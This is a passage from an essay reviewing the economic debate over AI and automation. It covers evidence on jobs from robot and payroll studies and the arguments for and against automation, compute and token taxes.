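Counting new jobs directly would avoid the circularity. The 2026 paper cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. This shows that new work matters, but not which inventions produced it. New jobs can also take years to be counted. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, but American statistical agencies didn't recognise the occupation until 2018.

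New jobs aren't always good ones. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues call these closer to "more work" than to "new work", because they require little expertise. An economist can measure expertise by how long a job takes to learn, without looking at its pay, so the distinction isn't circular. But a forecaster would have to predict how much expertise the new jobs will require as well as how many there will be.

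### The robot studies

Even in hindsight, researchers can't always tell automation from augmentation. In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States and found that industrial robots reduced employment. Smith lists later studies that found the opposite. In Canada and Spain, for instance, firms that adopted robots employed more people.

Both findings can be true. Imagine a town with three factories of 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and wins orders from the other two. It grows to 120 workers while its rivals shrink to 75 each. A study of firms would find that the robot buyer added 20 jobs, while a study of the town would find a net loss of 30. Firms that are already growing may also be more likely to buy robots, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are.

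Smith misses this difference when he describes the 2020 study as a comparison of companies. He has better evidence in Mann and Püttmann (2018), who used patents to track automation and found that it generally raised employment in local labour markets, though not in every area. This is much harder to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings, because one factory taking business from a neighbouring one can't explain a rise in employment across the local market. But patents cover many kinds of automation, and industrial robots may be worse for workers than the rest.

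Whether an official approves of a technology may also depend on whether they look at jobs or pay. In Japanese nursing homes, robot use was associated with higher employment, but existing nurses worked fewer hours and earned less.

### Is education pro-worker?

The 2026 paper tries to improve on the old distinction by asking whether a technology makes human expertise more valuable. Gans, one of the three Toronto economists, thinks this makes matters worse. Scarcity is part of what makes expertise valuable, so a technology that gives more people a capability tends to reduce that capability's value. Education has the same effect. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, until universal schooling ended their advantage. Gans argues that by the paper's logic, schooling would have mixed effects on workers, yet nobody considers it anti-worker.

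Acemoglu and colleagues could accept the comparison. They class expertise-levelling technology as ambiguous, not harmful, and say that a technology can fail their test and still be desirable. But if schooling can fail the test and still deserve public money, the test is a poor guide to what governments should fund. The paper's own proposals also suggest this, since it favours looser occupational licensing, which, as Gans notes, licensed workers such as doctors would hardly consider good for them.

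Gans would start from a market failure instead. Fossil fuels are a problem because their price leaves out the cost of pollution, and he asks what the price of AI leaves out. The paper's answer is that firms have an incentive to capture workers' wage premiums, but Gans can hardly see how that analysis leads to the technologies and policies the paper promotes.

### "We Must Act Now"

The dispute became more public in July 2026, when Brynjolfsson and three colleagues organised a short statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists sixteen Nobel laureates among more than 200 initial signatories, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported close to 2,000 signatories within days. The statement ends with a call to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers,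 had urged policymakers in a 2023 paper to look at outcomes rather than at whether a technology automates.

Acemoglu signed after helping to revise the text, and said he agreed most with the ending. Smith refused to sign. He objected that the statement named no policies, so signatories might be associated with whatever proposals came next. He also thought that steering was impossible and that nobody had explained who would do it.

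Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to building guardrails before anyone knows what AI will do. In his rewritten version of the letter, he asks for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to problems as they appear. Anton Korinek, another organiser, thinks there won't be time for that, because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

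Smith points out that American employment rates, including those of young graduates, are about the same as before ChatGPT. This is strong evidence against mass job losses so far. He also cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry but, as in the robot studies, the adopters may be growing by taking business from their rivals.

### Measuring use after deployment

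If nobody can classify a technology in advance, governments could watch how people use it. The most prominent attempt began in 2025 with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payroll records. In November of that year, the paper reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations.

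The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds no widespread job losses but a larger employment gap among young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew 10% in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The earlier 16% estimate is not comparable with these figures because it adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no similar gap.

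The best evidence that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters in practice comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used data from the AI company Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its model Claude by whether the AI does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with about 2 percentage points more employment growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

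These results are in tension with the Turing Transformation. In the call centre, AI helped novices most, but in the payroll data, novices are the ones firms have stopped hiring. A tool can make beginners more productive and still reduce the number an employer needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people get from textbooks and complements knowledge they get from experience.

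Critics have proposed other causes. Some point to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately, and adjusting for them barely changes the gap in the August revision. But their measure of interest-rate exposure mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in their payroll data.

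Education is a more serious difficulty. Among young workers, employment growth was 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for how many workers have degrees reduces the gap to 9 points. That adjustment might remove a separate problem affecting graduates, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

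Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap in young workers' employment. Even stronger evidence of causation would help with only some kinds of steering. The same Claude model automates work in one office and complements it in another, so usage data could inform rules or incentives for employers but would be of little use to a research funder assessing a tool that hasn't been built. The data also arrive late for the people affected. Stanford now updates its figures monthly, but by June 2026 the gap had been growing for more than three years.

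## Can taxes and subsidies steer technology, and at what cost?

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson favour subsidies for technologies that raise the labour share, as new tasks tend to do. They do not propose a tax on automation, but they keep the idea in reserve in case other measures fail. They accept that officials cannot yet distinguish automation from other uses of digital technology well enough to tax it.

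But a company could qualify for such a subsidy without changing its technology. Suppose a firm's office pays $50 in wages out of $60 of value added, and its automated plant pays $10 out of $40. The firm's labour share is 60%. If it spins off the plant as a separate company, the remaining firm's labour share rises to 83%, even though nobody's job has changed.

In their 2026 restatement (Brookings 2026), Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor rely more on the government as a customer. Public insurance programmes pay 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill, so they have a lot of influence over which AI tools hospitals buy. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to spread electronic health records, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But electronic records already existed in 2009. Creating a new kind of technology is harder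 and requires foresight that critics doubt officials have.

Steering technology also takes money. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which the three economists think is enough to make a difference. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. That is more than 400 times the federal research spending, though much of it will go on chips and data centres.

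### Does the tax code favour machines?

Taxes already influence how much firms automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% or more, but equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Suppose a worker would do a job for $80 and a machine would do it for $90. With a 25% tax on wages, the firm has to pay about $107 for the worker to take home $80. If the machine is untaxed, the firm buys it, and the economy spends $90 on a job that the worker would have done for $80.

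Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. They would tax labour less because they think other flaws in the labour market already hold employment down. In their model, switching to these rates raises employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The welfare gain is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, partly because people who take jobs give up time they value.

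These results depend on how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when investors keep 1% more of their returns, they supply 0.65% more capital. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, thinks most economists would expect a stronger response, and cites estimates of 6% to 14%. Raising the capital tax from 10% to 27% would cut the share of returns that investors keep from 90% to 73%. If returns before tax stayed the same, the supply of capital would fall by about 12% under Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption and by about 70% under the lowest estimate Zwick cites, which would leave workers with far fewer tools.

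Zwick's figures probably exaggerate the response to a permanent change, because they come from a temporary tax break that firms rush to use before it ends. But the Stanford economist Robert Hall also thought 0.65 was far too low. He said that if the supply of capital were infinitely responsive, the best tax on it would be around 10%, the US rate in the 2010s. Restrepo replied that the gains remain when the model uses higher values.

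Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, raised a point that is awkward for Acemoglu in particular. One reason for taxing labour lightly is that workers' bargaining power keeps wages so high that some people who want a job can't find one. If workers have lost much of that power since 1980, as *Power and Progress* maintains, this reason should have become weaker.

Other critics dispute the 5% figure. American firms can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. A firm that buys a $100 machine saves $21 in corporate tax, so the machine costs it $79 after the deduction. If the machine brings in $110 the following year, the firm pays 21% of that in tax and keeps $86.90. It has earned 10% on its $79, the same return it would have earned with no tax. Watson argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, a Tax Foundation paper,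 that this treats equipment and wages equally, because firms deduct wages immediately too. Michel agrees, and says the 2020 estimate is so low largely because it mishandles the timing of these deductions.

The gap remains when the timing of taxes is better accounted for. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) converts future taxes into today's money and includes the taxes that investors pay. Under the 2025 tax law, it estimates the rate on new corporate investment at 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software. But the rate on firm-specific training is also 1.8%, so the corporate tax code does not favour buying software over training staff.

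Michel argues that payroll taxes don't penalise hiring, because workers bear them through lower pay. This is true of people who would keep working for less. The worker in the example won't accept less than $80, so they lose the job because of the tax. The bias is therefore probably real, but correcting it by raising taxes on capital might achieve little. The Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 law's extra deductions to raise investment by only about 1.4%, so repealing them would probably not slow automation much.

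### Tax reform and automation taxes

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a government with the right taxes on labour and capital would have no reason to discourage firms from buying existing automation. They recommend an automation tax only if full reform of those taxes is politically impossible.

| Reform | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rates on labour and capital | 26.65% | None | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
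| Automation tax alone | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax with a lower capital tax | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

An automation tax is supposed to stop only the least useful automation. Of the two cable-pulling robots described earlier, one did $2,400 of electricians' work for $2,300 and the other did the same work for $1,400. A 10% tax would raise their costs to $2,530 and $1,540. Builders would give up the first robot, which saved them only $100 a building, and keep using the second.

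Tax officials would have to distinguish robots that replace workers from those that complement them. Katz doubts that they could, citing self-driving lorries as an example. The lorries might at first displace many drivers for a small saving, but later make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets open and local delivery jobs multiply. Zwick expects firms to relabel their machines to reduce their taxes. Existing deductions have already produced a profession, with its own society and code of ethics, of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings as equipment.

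Acemoglu agreed at the time that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought, and said that cutting payroll taxes and the subsidy to capital would help even without one. The 2026 paper proposes only equal marginal taxes on hiring and on investment. These objections do not apply to that reform, because cutting a tax on wages doesn't require anyone to classify machines. But the government would have to replace the lost revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports official estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion, so halving payroll taxes would lose more than twice what corporate taxes raise.

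### Compute and token taxes

By 2026 Johnson had become more open to taxing automation directly. Michel quotes him calling a compute tax, a levy on the computing power AI uses, "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. His allies disagree. Albrecht (2026) reports in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that Restrepo asked why anyone would want to raise the cost of everything that depends on computing, and that Brynjolfsson pointed to the existing penalty on labour. Albrecht would fix that penalty before creating a new tax.

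Albrecht's main objection comes from a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, under which governments should generally tax consumption rather than the inputs to production. If a hospital pays tax on the computing it uses to read scans but not on a slower method, it has a reason to keep the slower method. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek sits unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would pay such a tax, but many economists with no such connection hold the same view.

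Korinek and Lockwood would accept a token tax, a small charge on each piece of text an AI system processes, if it applied to consumers and exempted businesses. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, instead proposed a token tax on large companies' use of AI that would spare consumers. Steyer's version makes more sense for protecting jobs, since employers replace workers. Taxing consumers is a better way to raise money without discouraging investment, but it would do little to steer technology. A general consumption tax would also leave some of the bias against work, because it reduces what a wage will buy.

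Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can define a token precisely enough to tax it. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. But each developer decides how to divide text into tokens, so a tax per token would reward a company for using longer ones.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. A 10% tax on $1 trillion of AI use would raise $95 billion if use fell by 5%, but only $40 billion if it fell by 60%. In The American Prospect, the Texas congressman Greg Casar calls for an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". A tax can do some of each, as tobacco taxes do, but the better it protects jobs, the less money there will be for the programme.

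### The case for a temporary tax

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) provides the strongest theoretical support for taxing automation. Its argument starts from the fact that workers who lose their jobs to machines usually earn more again later but can't borrow the money they need in the meantime. The argument doesn't depend on a biased tax code or a preference for equality.

Suppose delaying a machine would give workers an extra $100 this year and cost $107 next year. A firm that can borrow at 5% would not want the delay, because it could raise $100 today and repay only $105. But a displaced worker with no savings or access to credit might give up $115 next year for $100 now. Firms ignore workers' lack of savings and credit when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too fast.

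In the version of the model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to American data, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%.

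Beraja and Zorzi answer economists who say that taxing automation must be inefficient, but their argument supports slowing automation, not steering inventors towards something else. They also assume that the government can't give displaced workers the money directly. Matching the benefit of the tax would cost about $20,000 for the average worker whose job is automated, far more in total than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade. Finally, they assume that officials can identify automation, which Katz and Zwick doubt.

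### What steering would cost

The better the automation, the more growth a country would give up by steering away from it. Stopping the $2,300 robot costs $100 a building, while stopping the $1,400 robot would cost $1,000. The case in *Power and Progress* is easier to make if AI is mostly so-so, like the $2,300 robot.

Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, argued in 2023 that AI's productivity gains are not small. GitHub's coding assistant had already raised some programmers' productivity by as much as 50%. Firms usually have to reorganise to get much out of AI, so he expects them to adopt it only where the gains are large, unless they are automating to avoid paying a wage premium.

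AI has become far more capable since then, and the 2026 Brookings paper contains some evidence for Gans. At the US patent office, an AI tool takes seconds to do searches that used to take hours. The paper tentatively counts the tool as pro-worker, but a manager could also use it to employ fewer examiners, and the savings would be too large for this to count as "so-so" automation.

Large gains on one task don't guarantee large gains for the economy. The same paper cites research in which adding AI to human judgement, or human judgement to AI, made decisions worse. According to ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, the Congressional Budget Office expects American productivity to grow by 1.4% a year between 2025 and 2035, less than half the rate in the best years of the 1960s.

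If AI turns out to be highly productive, a broad tax on it will be expensive, but there will also be more money to compensate people who lose out. Gordon and Patel describe a study by three economists in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, and most when it takes workers' jobs and the gains go to the rich. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, federal debt would fall below its current share of the economy. This favours taxing profits after the fact over deciding in advance which technologies deserve support.

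ITIF adds that a compute tax would push data centres abroad, to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. This is a weakness of taxing the machines, since data centres abroad can still serve American customers. A tax on AI services sold in the United States would be harder to escape.

### Free markets and inevitable automation

In her Cato Institute review, McCloskey objects to the idea that markets need correcting. Average incomes have risen about 3,000% in two centuries, she writes, and workers who missed out at first gained enormously in the end. She also argues that high profits attract competitors, who bring prices down. For example, department stores made fortunes until suburban shops copied them, and then Jeff Bezos reinvented the mail-order catalogue.

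McCloskey is careless with some of her numbers. She says that four of the five billion people alive in 1960 lived on $2 a day, but the world had only about three billion people then. The rise in living standards is still beyond dispute, and any policy that put it at risk would need a very good reason. But the rise doesn't prove that markets chose the best path, or that people who lose their jobs should wait decades for the benefits. Competition doesn't correct a bias towards automation either, because new firms will also replace workers if taxes or wage premiums make it profitable.

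ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, a reply to the Brookings paper from August 2026, points out that most displaced workers find new jobs. In the latest government survey, about 66% of people who had lost jobs they'd held for at least three years were working again, as were 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before.

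These figures show that displaced workers do find work again, which the Brookings paper doesn't deny. They cover people who lost jobs for any reason, including ordinary business failures, so they are weak evidence about automation. Beraja and Zorzi assume that displaced workers find new jobs, and the harm in their model comes from the wait. ITIF makes a better point when it notes that packers, cashiers and kitchen workers report low job satisfaction, and some would welcome automation if they could find something better.

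Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that aims to automate all work, claimed in 2025 that full automation is unavoidable. Its founders argued that AI able to replace workers entirely will outcompete AI that only assists them, and that people independently invent the same things so often that nobody can hold a technology back for long. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its argument explains why someone will invent a machine better than it explains how quickly others will adopt it. The speed of adoption matters because a temporary tax only has to slow it.

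But foreign competition limits what one country can do. Katz cites a study of France in which automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others. A government that discouraged automation in exporting industries could lose the jobs it was trying to protect.

### What critics would do instead

Smith wrote on Noahpinion that the book failed to convince him innovation needs steering. He prefers wage subsidies and sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay for a whole industry. Katz thinks subsidizing workers at risk of displacement is more practical than taxing automation. In the earlier example, a $20 subsidy would cut the employer's cost for the worker from $107 to $87, below the machine's $90, so the worker would get the job. A wage subsidy therefore does much the same thing as the tax reform Acemoglu wants. Sectoral bargaining could have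 the opposite effect, because higher wages give firms another reason to automate unless unions also have a say over technology.

ITIF would spend more on training and improve unemployment insurance. Watson would let firms deduct every kind of training and strengthen the tax credit for low-paid workers. Training doesn't require officials to predict which inventions will help workers, but somebody still has to predict which skills employers will want. Beraja and Zorzi also note that programmes to help people change jobs have a mixed record.

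David Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, thinks Acemoglu and Johnson have the wrong goal. They want technology to create more good jobs, while he wants it to reduce how much people have to work. He would welcome automation as long as workers got shorter hours without losing pay. Employers are unlikely to offer that voluntarily, so his plan needs strong unions or new laws at least as much as theirs does.

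Dean Baker would change the rules that already favour the wealthy. He has long argued that patents and copyrights are government policies that shift income to the rich by making drugs, software and other products expensive. Weakening them would lower prices and shrink large fortunes whatever direction technology took. The Brookings paper would instead expand intellectual property by giving new legal rights to people whose work companies use to train AI.
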